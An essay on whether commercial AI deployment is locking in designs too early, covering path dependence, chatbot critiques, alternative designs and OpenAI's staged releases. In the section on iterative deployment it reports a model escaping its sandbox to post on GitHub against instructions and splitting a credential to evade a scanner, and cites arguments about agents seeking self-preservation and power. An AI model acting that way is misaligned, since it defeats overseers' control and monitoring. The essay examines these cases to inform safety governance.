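# Is commercial deployment fixing the design of AI too early? Path dependence, staged release and the case for early governance

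## What it would mean for AI to be locked in

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) people use today comes from companies that sell it as a service. They build large general-purpose models and offer them to the public and to firms as chat assistants, as interfaces through which other software can call the model, and as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The commercial service path is the development that these sales fund and steer. Some writers claim that this path is fixing AI's basic structure, its products and the norms around it before anyone knows which designs are best. Others reply that developers find and repair faults by deploying systems. The debate takes its main terms from economics and the history of technology, where scholars have argued for about forty years over whether markets can get stuck with inferior technologies.

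### How companies make and sell a model

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Engineers call these strengths weights. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand; training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, most of the leading models use one kind of network, the transformer. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. Its distinctive part is "attention", a mechanism that picks out which parts of the input are most relevant to the part being processed. In the sentence "the nurse handed the boy his coat", attention allows the model to connect "his" with "boy". The transformer is an architecture, meaning the basic structure of a model, as distinct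 from the product a company builds on it.

The expensive step in making a model is pre-training. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful to customers. Developers then adapt it through post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, reward the answers that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Finally, they join the model to other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests, to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5 in 2025, with the parts that a user sees.

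A company can redo some of these steps much more easily than others. After release, developers gather feedback and often fix problems by fine-tuning the model further or changing the components around it, without repeating pre-training. Changing the architecture usually means pre-training a new base model.

Customers mainly use the finished system through a website or app, or by having their own software send it requests over an application programming interface (API). A shop can therefore run a customer-service chatbot on a model that it does not own and cannot inspect. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

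The commercial service path took shape quickly. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and in 2020 it began selling programmers access to the larger GPT-3 through an API. It opened ChatGPT to the public for free in November 2022 and added a paid subscription a few months later. Agents such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code became a serious product in 2025, as companies gave models memory, a web browser and the use of a computer so they could pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), Schieferdecker describes agents that plan, carry out, check and revise software development across several steps, and argues that they are changing how the software industry produces software.

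The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people used general-purpose AI for work and learning by the end of 2025. Companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into the infrastructure to train and run it, and developing one leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions. These sums do not prove that anything is locked in, but they buy data centres and equipment that their owners will want to keep using. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that such long-lived and expensive assets create their own inertia.

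### From path dependence to lock-in

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur illustrates lock-in with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers are free to choose either side of the road. The drivers have no preference, and at first some keep left and others keep right. But each driver does better on the side that most others use, so once one side gets far enough ahead, everybody ends up on it. Which side wins may depend on something as minor as where the first traffic lights stood or a dog running into the road.

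The island shows path dependence, which means that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. In *Path dependence*, Puffert contrasts this with outcomes that can be explained by present conditions alone, such as the available technology and people's preferences. Each side of the road also has increasing returns to adoption, which means that a technology becomes more attractive to the next adopter as more people adopt it. A switching cost is what a user, firm or industry must spend or give up to change from one option to another. It is likely to be high for a lone driver who tries the other side of the road. Lock-in is the state in which switching costs are so high that users and makers stay with the chosen option even if another would serve them better.

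Arthur's point is that a side's winning is not evidence that it is better or worse. Left and right may be equally good, in which case the island has lost nothing by settling on one.

Some writers on AI define "lock-in" more strictly than others. *Expert Assessment* reserves the term for cases in which a past choice has made the alternatives effectively unattainable, while Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), applies it to choices that have become difficult to reverse. The weaker sense suits AI better, because almost everything about the technology can be changed, but nearly always with some difficulty.

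Returns can rise with adoption for several reasons. Makers may learn to produce something better or more cheaply as they make more of it, or each user may gain from the presence of other users. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) adds that users can also benefit each other indirectly. For example, people who own a popular computer benefit because programmers write more software for it. AI could have all of these effects. Feedback from users helps developers improve their systems, and a widely used interface gives other programmers a reason to build tools for it. How strong these effects are has to be settled by evidence.

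Paul David, the economic historian who, with Arthur, did most to spread the idea, looked for lock-in where three conditions hold together. In Puffert's summary, the parts of a system must fit one another, users must gain from sharing one technique, and investments must be hard to undo. The island meets all three once its steering wheels, road signs and drivers' reflexes suit one side of the road. Changing any one of these alone makes matters worse, and changing them all together requires a great many people to agree. Schieferdecker sees a similar interdependence in AI, where models, development tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills reinforce one another.

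### One supplier or one design

People use "lock-in" for two different problems, that of a customer who cannot leave a supplier and that of an industry that can build only one kind of thing. In Klemperer's account, a buyer faces switching costs when it has made an investment specific to one seller, such as training its staff on that seller's software, and would have to make it again for another. Network effects act on the whole market and can move all of it to a single option. Farrell and Klemperer include both problems in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) when they write of early choices that bind "customers or even markets".

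How dependent customers become on AI companies is disputed. Schieferdecker warns that firms may shape their working methods, knowledge bases and tests around one provider's models until switching is no longer worth the cost. They would then depend on that provider for the way they produce software as well as for the software itself. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) is less pessimistic about firms that write their own software with AI's help. Several providers offer comparable capabilities and the firm's code remains portable, so switching model providers should cost less than switching an ordinary business application. The paper adds that firms that buy finished software may become more dependent, as vendors add AI features that are awkward to give up.

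Even if the calmer view is right, not much follows about the design of AI. A firm that leaves OpenAI for Anthropic or Google will most likely exchange one transformer behind a paid interface for another. The sellers may compete fiercely while all selling the same kind of machine. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps rivals catch up cheaply and so weakens the leader's hold on the market, but it does not by itself bring a different architecture into use. Conversely, many designs could be on sale while every customer is locked in to its own supplier.

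### Four things that might become fixed

"The design of AI" refers to several things. In *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (2006), Murmann and Frenken reviewed decades of research on dominant designs, roughly, the designs that win out in a class of products and that makers then take for granted. They treat a complex product as a hierarchy of parts, some of which can stay the same for years while others change quickly. The parts that affect many functions are the hardest to change successfully.

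AI fits this picture rather well, since the transformer has stayed while the methods around it have changed. Earlier gains came largely from using larger models, more data and more computing power in initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that from 2025 gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

The deepest level at which AI could be locked in is its architecture. If chips, software libraries and training methods all came to suit only the transformer, other architectures might never be properly tested, whatever products people used. But a company that found a better architecture could put it behind the same chat window without most customers noticing.

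The form of an AI product can change or become fixed while the underlying architecture stays the same. Developers made agents, for example, by surrounding existing kinds of model with software that supplies tools and memory and lets the model work through a plan. If the public came to expect a single talkative assistant for every purpose, that product might also last through several changes of architecture.

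The business model could also be locked in, including who pays, for what, and who keeps the weights. A developer can rent out access to a closed model or publish the weights of a technically similar one, and Jedlička observes that these two policies already lead to differences in how AI is governed and adopted. A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

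Norms are settled expectations about how people build, release, oversee and use AI, whether or not they are written into law. They include how much testing a company does before a release and how much it tells outsiders. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of their most capable models. Such measures remain largely voluntary, though a few governments have begun to turn some of them into law. A legislature could change these norms without changing any model, and companies might still be judging their own safety after the industry had moved through several architectures. Regulation can also become locked in. *Expert Assessment* uses the term "governance lock-in" for a regulatory focus so narrow that it covers only AI's direct environmental effects.

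So each of the four can become fixed without the others, although a choice about one may still affect the rest. Jedlička suggests that early decisions about training data, post-training and governance leave "foundational imprints" that may pass to later models. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but finding out how durable the imprints are would require comparing successive models.

### When settling is too early

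*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990) proposed a general model in which a breakthrough opens a period of intense variation, a single dominant design emerges, and incremental improvement follows. Since technologies often settle on a design, the complaint about AI is that it is settling before anyone could know what to settle on, not that it is settling at all. For that complaint to hold, three things must be true.

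For AI to be locked in, there must be other architectures, products, business models or norms that someone could actually develop, because otherwise society gives up nothing by committing itself. Ruling out these alternatives means losing what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Klemperer counts this loss among the costs of a market that tips entirely to one network, since a technology that looks inferior now might later have become the better one.

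Lock-in is premature only if the relative merits of the alternatives are also unknown. If everyone had good reason to think the transformer best, the industry could hardly settle on it too soon. Puffert reports David's worry that lock-in can happen too quickly, before anyone knows how well the different paths would turn out. Murmann and Frenken say that in a new class of products, the only way to reduce this uncertainty is to create different designs and get feedback from users. Both sides of the AI dispute can use this point, since it supports releasing products and equally supports keeping their designs varied.

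For AI to be locked in, the cost of changing its design must also be rising. If leaving the transformer will cost no more in 2030 than it does now, waiting to see how it does will do little harm. Uniformity at one moment does not show that the cost is rising. Among the cases that Murmann and Frenken tabulate, one design dominated aircraft only from 1933 to 1942 and another dominated motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949, after which variety grew again. Helicopters and microcomputers, by contrast, became more alike.

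All three conditions have to hold of the same thing. Proof that firms struggle to leave their suppliers, added to proof that nobody knows the best architecture, does not amount to a case that the architecture is settling too early. The dispute about the commercial service path accordingly turns on four points:

- Whether markets really do get stuck with inferior technologies, or whether buyers and sellers with money at stake usually find a way out.
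- How hard it is now to change AI's architecture, products, business model and norms, and whether it is getting harder.
- Which faults deployment has exposed and corrected, and which it has made more difficult to remove.
- How to weigh early governance against waiting. Early governance means rules, standards or public investment that come before a technology's harms are well documented and its form is settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difficulty the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that fail or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime.

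## The case that commercial service is fixing AI too early

Critics of the commercial service path come from several fields, and each tends to make only part of the argument. Put together, and as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. Several different kinds of AI were possible when companies began selling general-purpose models.
2. The chat assistant was the first to sell on a huge scale, so it attracted the money, the users and the data.
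3. Programmers then built tools around it, workers learned skills that suited it, and the public got used to it.
4. All this made it more expensive to change course before anyone had compared the chat assistant with the alternatives.
5. Because companies picked the design that brought in revenue, they had little reason to pick the one that was safest or best for the public.

Hardly anyone disputes that other designs existed or that chat assistants attracted enormous sums. Tools and habits have visibly formed around these assistants, though nobody knows how firmly people are attached to those habits. The claim that changing the design will get harder is mostly a prediction, since few companies have tried it. One possible cause is the "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the chips already on the market. Companies plainly do choose products that sell, but whether safety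 or the public has lost out as a result is a judgement about alternatives that nobody has built on the same scale.

The argument depends mostly on the rising cost of change. Without it, the industry could switch whenever something better came along, and the rest of the argument would only describe a popular product.

### The charges against the chatbot

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that one product has crowded out others. The paper uses "chatbot" to mean general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not customer-service bots or assistants for a single profession. It describes the industry's move to these products as one of the most abrupt shifts in recent decades to a single way of using computers. Many earlier AI systems worked without conversation, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures,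 and FourCastNet, which forecasts the weather.

A search engine returns a list of sources for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer without showing the choices behind it. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this steers people towards popular views while making them feel in control. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues asked models of different sizes and families for a metaphor for time, and all of them gave one of two answers.

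They also worry about skills. A spreadsheet shows its assumptions in its formulas, but a chatbot goes straight from the question to finished text, so people who rely on it may gradually lose the ability to do the steps in between. Some employers speed this up by "tokenmaxxing", or encouraging staff to use as much AI as possible whether or not the work improves. Chatbots also take over the drafting and summarising through which junior staff used to learn their trade. If this goes on for long enough, firms will have fewer people who can work without a chatbot, which would be a switching cost.

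Other criticisms concern harm to people who may never have chosen to use a chatbot. Anyone who can type a request can now make a fake sexual image of someone else. Data centres in the United States imposed public-health costs of $6.7 billion in 2023, according to an estimate that Ghosh and colleagues cite, and poorer communities bore more than their share. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a cycle in which chatbots attract money and talent, alternatives become harder to find, and people come to depend on chatbots even more.

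The evidence for these charges is uneven. The experiment on metaphors tested existing models, but the loss of skills is largely a prediction, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to study the longer-term effects. Several of the harms also do not depend on chatbots. Ghosh and colleagues mention websites that turn an uploaded photograph into a nude image without any conversation, and they accept that data centres push up electricity prices for other reasons too.

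They warn that cognitive and social harms may reach "irreversible levels", but they conclude that the dominance of chatbots is "neither inevitable nor irreversible". They object that conversation has become the default for everyone, though they accept that it suits some people particularly well, such as language learners and people with certain disabilities.

### Who chose this direction

In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, written in early 2024, Sarah Myers West attributes the state of the industry to the few firms that control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour. West helps to run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In her account, these firms have influenced academic research for over a decade, including which work advances a career, which papers win prestige at conferences and what counts as the leading edge. She argues that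 they increase their lead by pushing for ever larger models, which need resources that only they can supply.

Myers West and her colleague Amba Kak take this further in their response to Morozov's essay *The AI We Deserve* (*Boston Review*, 2024). They date the turn to a 2012 paper on AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images. After that, methods that needed huge amounts of data and computing power came to dominate the field. They call it "no coincidence" that the belief that bigger is better suits the companies with the most data and computing power. But those companies would also have favoured big models if big models simply worked better, so the fit with their interests doesn't show whether those interests or better performance led the field to adopt them.

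Myers West and Kak make a stronger argument about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They argue that the industry's widely adopted benchmarks now define what counts as an advance. If they are right, a different kind of AI could look like a failure merely because people tested it on what chat assistants do well.

Myers West thinks none of this was inevitable. She points out that over almost 70 years "AI" has meant expert systems, robotics and neural networks, and that its direction "remains open to change". That history should encourage anyone who wants a new direction, but it also weakens the claim that the field gets stuck. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a later AI Now report, is more about power than design. It argues that the push to put AI products everywhere gives companies power far beyond their money.

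The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone want governments to help choose AI's dominant design. In a 2024 column for Project Syndicate, they argue that companies, governments and universities struggle over which design becomes dominant, and that this struggle affects how centralised and proprietary the technology becomes. They fear that AI companies will follow Google and Amazon, which, in their account, made themselves gatekeepers and then charged more and more for access to users while the quality of information fell.

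Mazzucato and Gernone take the internet as their model. A US defence agency coordinated the work of the internet's early designers, who followed an "end-to-end" principle, under which the network only carries data and people are free to build what they like on top. Mazzucato and Gernone doubt that private companies would have chosen such an open design. They contrast the internet with the telephone, where in 1955 AT&T persuaded the regulator to ban a noise-reducing device by claiming the sole right to improve the network. For AI, they want governments to invest early and attach conditions to public money, such as openness, high labour standards and a share of the profits.

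The internet is a mixed example, however. In *Trust Issues*, another response to Morozov, Schneier and Sanders (2024) observe that the internet did not flourish until "the capitalists got hold of it", and that most of today's users have known only a corporate internet. Its open underlying design did not stop a few firms from dominating what people built on it.

Morozov thinks AI went wrong long before ChatGPT. He argues that the military, government and corporate bodies that backed AI during the Cold War wanted efficient administration, and that researchers came to define intelligence as solving problems and reaching goals. He would rather have seen computers that help people imagine other futures and discover purposes they did not start with.

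His best example of the commercial pressure is a language-learning app he built with ChatGPT's help in less than an afternoon. The services behind the app charge for use, so OpenAI has no reason to encourage him to reuse answers that other people have already received, even though sharing them would save energy. This small case shows how a company's source of revenue can affect what it builds.

Schneier and Sanders agree that corporate power has largely captured AI, but they see nothing wrong with solving problems. They worry about trust, because a handful of firms decide in secret what data to use and whose biases to allow. They want governments and civil society to build public models. Their examples include BLOOM, which a research collaboration developed in 2022 with public computing power, and SEA-LION, the Singaporean government's model for Southeast Asian languages.

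Both of these are large language models, like the ones companies sell. Schneier and Sanders would change the business model and the norms while keeping the basic technology. Morozov replies that this does not go far enough, because calling AI "democratic" does not change its purpose. He wants a political movement to take technological development away from capitalism altogether. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who also responded to the essay, warns that government control may be no improvement, given today's governments. His warning applies equally to Morozov's proposal and to Mazzucato and Gernone's.

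### Two designs the market may have passed over

Ghosh and colleagues describe one alternative, the task-specific AI tool, which does one job within a person's existing work. It takes defined inputs and produces results that the user can inspect. The user still has to frame the problem and judge the answer, and so keeps skills that a chatbot might erode. Someone might move a slider and watch the result change instead of typing a request. Engineers could also build a larger system from separate components and replace one that worked badly without replacing the rest.

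The market may not have entirely passed these tools over. Ghosh and colleagues refer to "the decline of specialized systems" but give no figures for it, and some of their examples come from companies that also sell chatbots. Anthropic's Claude Design lets people edit a design directly on a canvas, and Google's NotebookLM works from documents the user supplies and cites them.

They also concede that specialised tools relying on the same few suppliers of computing power and the same badly paid workers would do much of the same harm, so they call for public investment in computing and enforceable labour protections as well as new interfaces. They would use government purchasing to favour task-specific systems, and would improve chatbots themselves, for example by having them offer several answers where more than one view is reasonable.

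A more radical alternative would change what developers train AI to do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object to the leading companies' increasing focus on agents. They argue that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to rule out unwanted behaviour, and that an agent with almost any goal may find it useful to keep itself running and gain power. They propose "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without acting to change it.

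The system would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so an answer would come with a probability. If asked about a new drug, for instance, the system might estimate the chance that the drug works and explain why, but it would not try to get the drug approved.

Even a forecast can change events such as elections. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training would have a single best solution and more computation would bring the system closer to it. By contrast, they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing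 power.

They propose using Scientist AI to help human scientists, to support safer research on even more capable AI, and to check agents' actions. In this last role, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

In 2025 Scientist AI was still a research plan, so companies had no finished product to turn down. Nobody knew how useful the system would be or whether it would stay free of goals of its own. The market might neglect it, since a customer who wants a trip booked will pay for an agent that books it. But the two designs could also be sold together. A company that sells agents might want a Scientist AI to check them, in which case the success of agents would create demand for Scientist AI.

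### Building willing servants

Companies build both chat assistants and agents to serve people. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that this could one day be wrong. His argument applies only if some future AI systems have moral status, meaning they matter for their own sake, as humans and many animals do. He presumes there is no moral concern for now.

Bales considers the case most favourable to the servant's makers, in which the AI wants only to serve, enjoys serving, never has to do anything immoral and could leave at any time. He argues that creating it would still impair its autonomy, which he understands as governing oneself instead of having one's actions and desires imposed from outside.

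One problem is that an AI that vacuums only because someone else wants a clean room gets all its aims from other people. Bales compares it to a wife who devotes herself entirely to her husband's wishes, though even she would have some desires of her own. Another problem is that, although everyone's desires have causes, the AI's makers would have chosen its desires in order to get a useful tool. Bales concludes that there is a moral reason against creating such an AI, though other reasons might outweigh it.

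An obvious reply is that a being that loves its work has nothing to complain about. Bales's answer assumes that a person's autonomy depends partly on their relations with others and partly on how they came to have their desires. He admits that both assumptions are controversial. Anyone who thinks that only the AI's present state of mind matters is unlikely to agree with him.

Bales notes that people have obvious incentives to create AI servants, since they would make life easier and nobody would need to pay them a fair wage. Commercial service could make building such servants the industry's default. If companies keep selling obedience, their income and their customers' habits may depend on willing servants by the time anyone has good evidence about whether AI systems have moral status.

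A company could try to build something different. Bales suspects that an AI could remain autonomous if its creator chose its goals for the AI's own flourishing and left it substantial freedom in pursuing them. But customers would have little reason to pay for such an AI. All of this is a prediction that depends on a large condition, which may never hold. If it does hold, market demand will be a poor guide, because the one wronged may be the product rather than the customer.

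### Whether the most useful product won

Perhaps the industry converged on the chat assistant because it is useful. Huge numbers of people have adopted it, and even critics of the companies admire their products. Morozov writes that in over two decades of studying languages he had never used a tool so powerful. Schneier and Sanders point to GPQA, a multiple-choice test of scientific reasoning, on which the scores of OpenAI's models rose from about 30 per cent in November 2022 to 78 per cent in 2024, above the level of experts with doctorates. If people tried the product and liked it, its success may not be premature.

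The critics can reply that people compared the chat assistant only with other designs that had received investment, since they could not buy products that nobody had built. A high score on GPQA does little to answer this objection, because it shows that the models got better at answering questions, not that a question-answering assistant was the best thing to build.

A little evidence suggests that people do not always like the usual design best. Most voice products present themselves as a helpful assistant whatever the user is doing. *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (Desai, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with one whose manner changed depending on whether the user was giving a command, looking for information, chatting or correcting a mistake. In a study of 91 people, the changing version did better on enjoyment, likability and willingness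 to adopt it. But both versions were conversational, so the study did not test how a quite different kind of tool would have done. Desai and colleagues also accept that a consistent character has advantages, since users know what to expect.

The reply about investment applies to every design that never got any money, including the bad ones, so it cannot show that the industry missed something better. Chat assistants also had well-funded rivals. Search engines and office software had decades of investment, yet many people turned to chat assistants for some of the same jobs. Specialised AI had rich backers too, such as Google, whose DeepMind laboratory built AlphaFold.

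According to *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, Morozov objects to democratic investment systems that ask in advance what a technology is for, because people could then never discover its purpose by experimenting. The essay responds that resources are scarce, so pursuing some possibilities widely always comes at the expense of others. Companies make the same kind of choice when they build data centres for chat assistants, but they do not have to justify it to the public.

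The critics have a stronger argument when they ask who finds a product useful. Buyers judge a product by what it does for them, and have little reason to consider the person in a fake image, the household near a data centre or the risk that people will lose control of an agent. Chat assistants and agents could outsell every alternative in fair competition and still be worse for safety or for the public. To find out, someone would have to build the alternatives well enough to compare them, and customers may never pay for that.

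## The case that releasing AI in stages makes it safer

Defenders of the commercial service path reply that releasing AI systems early can make them safer, because people learn much of what is wrong with a system by using it. Under iterative deployment, a developer releases systems in stages and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI has made this an explicit principle, but it also earns money from much of what it releases, so its reasons deserve scrutiny.

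### Sudden or gradual progress

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI is roughly a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person.

OpenAI says it used to hold a discontinuous view of AI progress and now holds a continuous one. On the continuous view, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". On the discontinuous view, AI systems solve toy problems until one of them suddenly changes the world. Developers can't learn much about that system from the much weaker ones before it, so they can only rehearse by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they look. OpenAI thinks this difference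 explains why people disagreed about ChatGPT. Those who expected a sudden jump saw its release as bad for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

OpenAI argues that staged release has three benefits, which do not all require the same kind of release. One is that use exposes faults that tests miss, because customers do things that testers did not think to try. OpenAI does not expect to predict every problem from theory, so it assesses systems both before and after release.

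Release also gives society time to adapt. A school that encounters a clumsy essay-writing program one year can change its exams before a good program arrives. This requires people outside the company to know about the program, and preferably to have tried it.

The remaining benefit of steady release is that it avoids a sudden one. OpenAI calls it an advantage for safety that AI models have become more useful step by step, in public. If a company instead improved its models in private for five years and then released the latest, the public would face five years of progress and undiscovered faults at once. But the jump would be much smaller if the company slowed its research as well as its releases. The risk of a sudden jump is therefore a reason not to let unreleased improvements build up, and selling each new model is only one way to prevent that.

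### How the feedback loop works

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a clear example of the feedback loop. It describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods and was using only internally at the time.

1. The developer releases the system to a limited group. OpenAI allowed some internal use and monitored it.
2. The developer watches what happens. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the software barrier around it and also posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, as the rules of the benchmark it was working on asked.
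3. The developer works out what went wrong. OpenAI paused access and concluded that its safeguards judged one action at a time, whereas the trouble lay in the whole sequence.
4. The developer repairs the system. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the entire sequence and can pause it.
5. The developer widens access and starts watching again. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, then restored limited access.

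This loop can make AI safer only if somebody notices the faults. In another incident, the same model split a security credential into two pieces so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI could easily tell why, because the model wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was getting round the scanner. Without that explanation, the behaviour would have been harder to catch. Faults that affect many users slightly, such as marginally worse advice for one group of patients, may also go unnoticed.

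For staged release to make AI safer, the harm from early releases must also be recoverable. A developer can apologise for a chatbot that insults a customer and then fix it, but learning from a chatbot that helps somebody start an epidemic would not undo the harm.

The developer must also be able to withdraw the system. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Switching a model off also does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but other people had already seen the model's method and used it in their own benchmark entries. The method was a way to train a small language model in fewer steps,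 so no harm came of it.

Finally, the lessons have to carry over to the next system. OpenAI regards insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with small changes between them, but he doubts that OpenAI's models will always change so little (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

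The continuous view doesn't fully answer Trager's doubt, because gradual progress in ability can still have sudden consequences. A model that can carry out nine of the ten steps of a break-in does little damage, but a slightly better model that can carry out all ten gets in.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that predicted the next word and could write several coherent paragraphs. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release this version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

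Some researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model was sensible, while others called it a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without providing evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision against an open letter calling for the full model's release.

In May 2019 OpenAI announced that it would release the versions of GPT-2 one after another. It published the second, with 355 million parameters, and shared the larger ones with outside partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists four partner institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with the model, and the universities of Oregon and Texas worked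 on bias and on detecting machine-written text.

The third version, with 774 million parameters, came out in August. OpenAI planned to release the last and largest version a few months later but said that misuse, or a partner's findings, could change that plan. It had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so holding back the largest version was doing less and less to delay access to similar models.

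OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November. Readers in Cornell's study had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the third version and 6.07 for the second. OpenAI said that the small increase over the third version made it more inclined to release the model. Staged release is meant to work this way, with research informing each decision to release. But the Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector also caught only about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone.

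OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but it had limited means of finding any. Solaiman and colleagues describe monitoring public forums, where they found people with little technical skill discussing misuse. They say that states and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe. The lack of visible misuse also does not show that the delay helped, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. And since OpenAI published the weights each time, it could have held back the next version but could not have withdrawn one that turned out to be dangerous.

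### Brundage's charge

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributes its handling of GPT-2 to the discontinuous view, which led it to treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped write both the original announcement and the later report, accused the company in March 2025 of rewriting history. Nolan reports that he said OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, as iterative deployment requires, and that none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

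His larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was making caution look alarmist, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Without it, the company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous attitude to advanced AI.

The documents of 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of the history. The February announcement is about misuse and never mentions AGI. But OpenAI has a fair reply about the first three months. In February it said only that it was withholding the trained model and would discuss its strategy again in six months, and it did not announce a series of releases. MIT Technology Review (2019) later wrote that OpenAI had "revised its stance" in May.

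OpenAI can also say that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal. Its February announcement described the decision as an early case of safety concerns that would probably grow, and in November OpenAI hoped that the full process would help developers of more powerful models. But people also rehearse for dangers that grow gradually, so this does not show that the caution came from a belief in sudden AGI.

OpenAI may have conceded a little. In its statement, it now says it "initially didn't release" GPT-2, but the word "initially" is missing from the version the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

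OpenAI's best defence on the burden of proof is the rest of its statement, most of which Brundage praised. There, OpenAI argues that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and promises to work on safeguards for dangers that have not yet appeared. People who took part in the original GPT-2 decision disagree about what it taught them. Jack Clark, who also worked on GPT-2, later drew a warning from the episode that is closer to OpenAI's than to Brundage's. Willison quotes him as saying that it is a "big problem" to justify policy now by imagined future risks.

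Brundage nevertheless has good reason to worry about how OpenAI uses the example, because a company that becomes less careful after every false alarm will be least careful when a model really is dangerous. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody could be sure of that in February 2019, and the caution delayed the full release by nine months. Mowshowitz argues that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that the purpose of releasing the model in stages was to test them while OpenAI could still stop.

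### Failures that cannot be undone

Staged release helps only if the early failures are small. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. Mowshowitz agrees that iterative deployment is a good policy for now, but he expects later models to differ in ways that make old precautions stop working, perhaps just as failure becomes more dangerous. He finds it strange for a company to release a model to find out whether it is safe when the company is very unsure and could not take the model back.

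Hidden failures make this worse. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, such as safety training, testing and monitoring, all of which would have to fail before an accident. Mowshowitz replies that the layers may fail together, because the skills that let a model get past one would mostly let it get past the others. A series of uneventful releases would then be weak evidence of safety, since the conditions that would reveal a fault might not yet have occurred. He concludes that developers must use iterative deployment partly to work out when to stop.

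OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future models may be unacceptable even given their benefits. It might test such models in secure settings, restrict them to constrained environments or trusted users, or release only their outputs, such as the design of a new drug.

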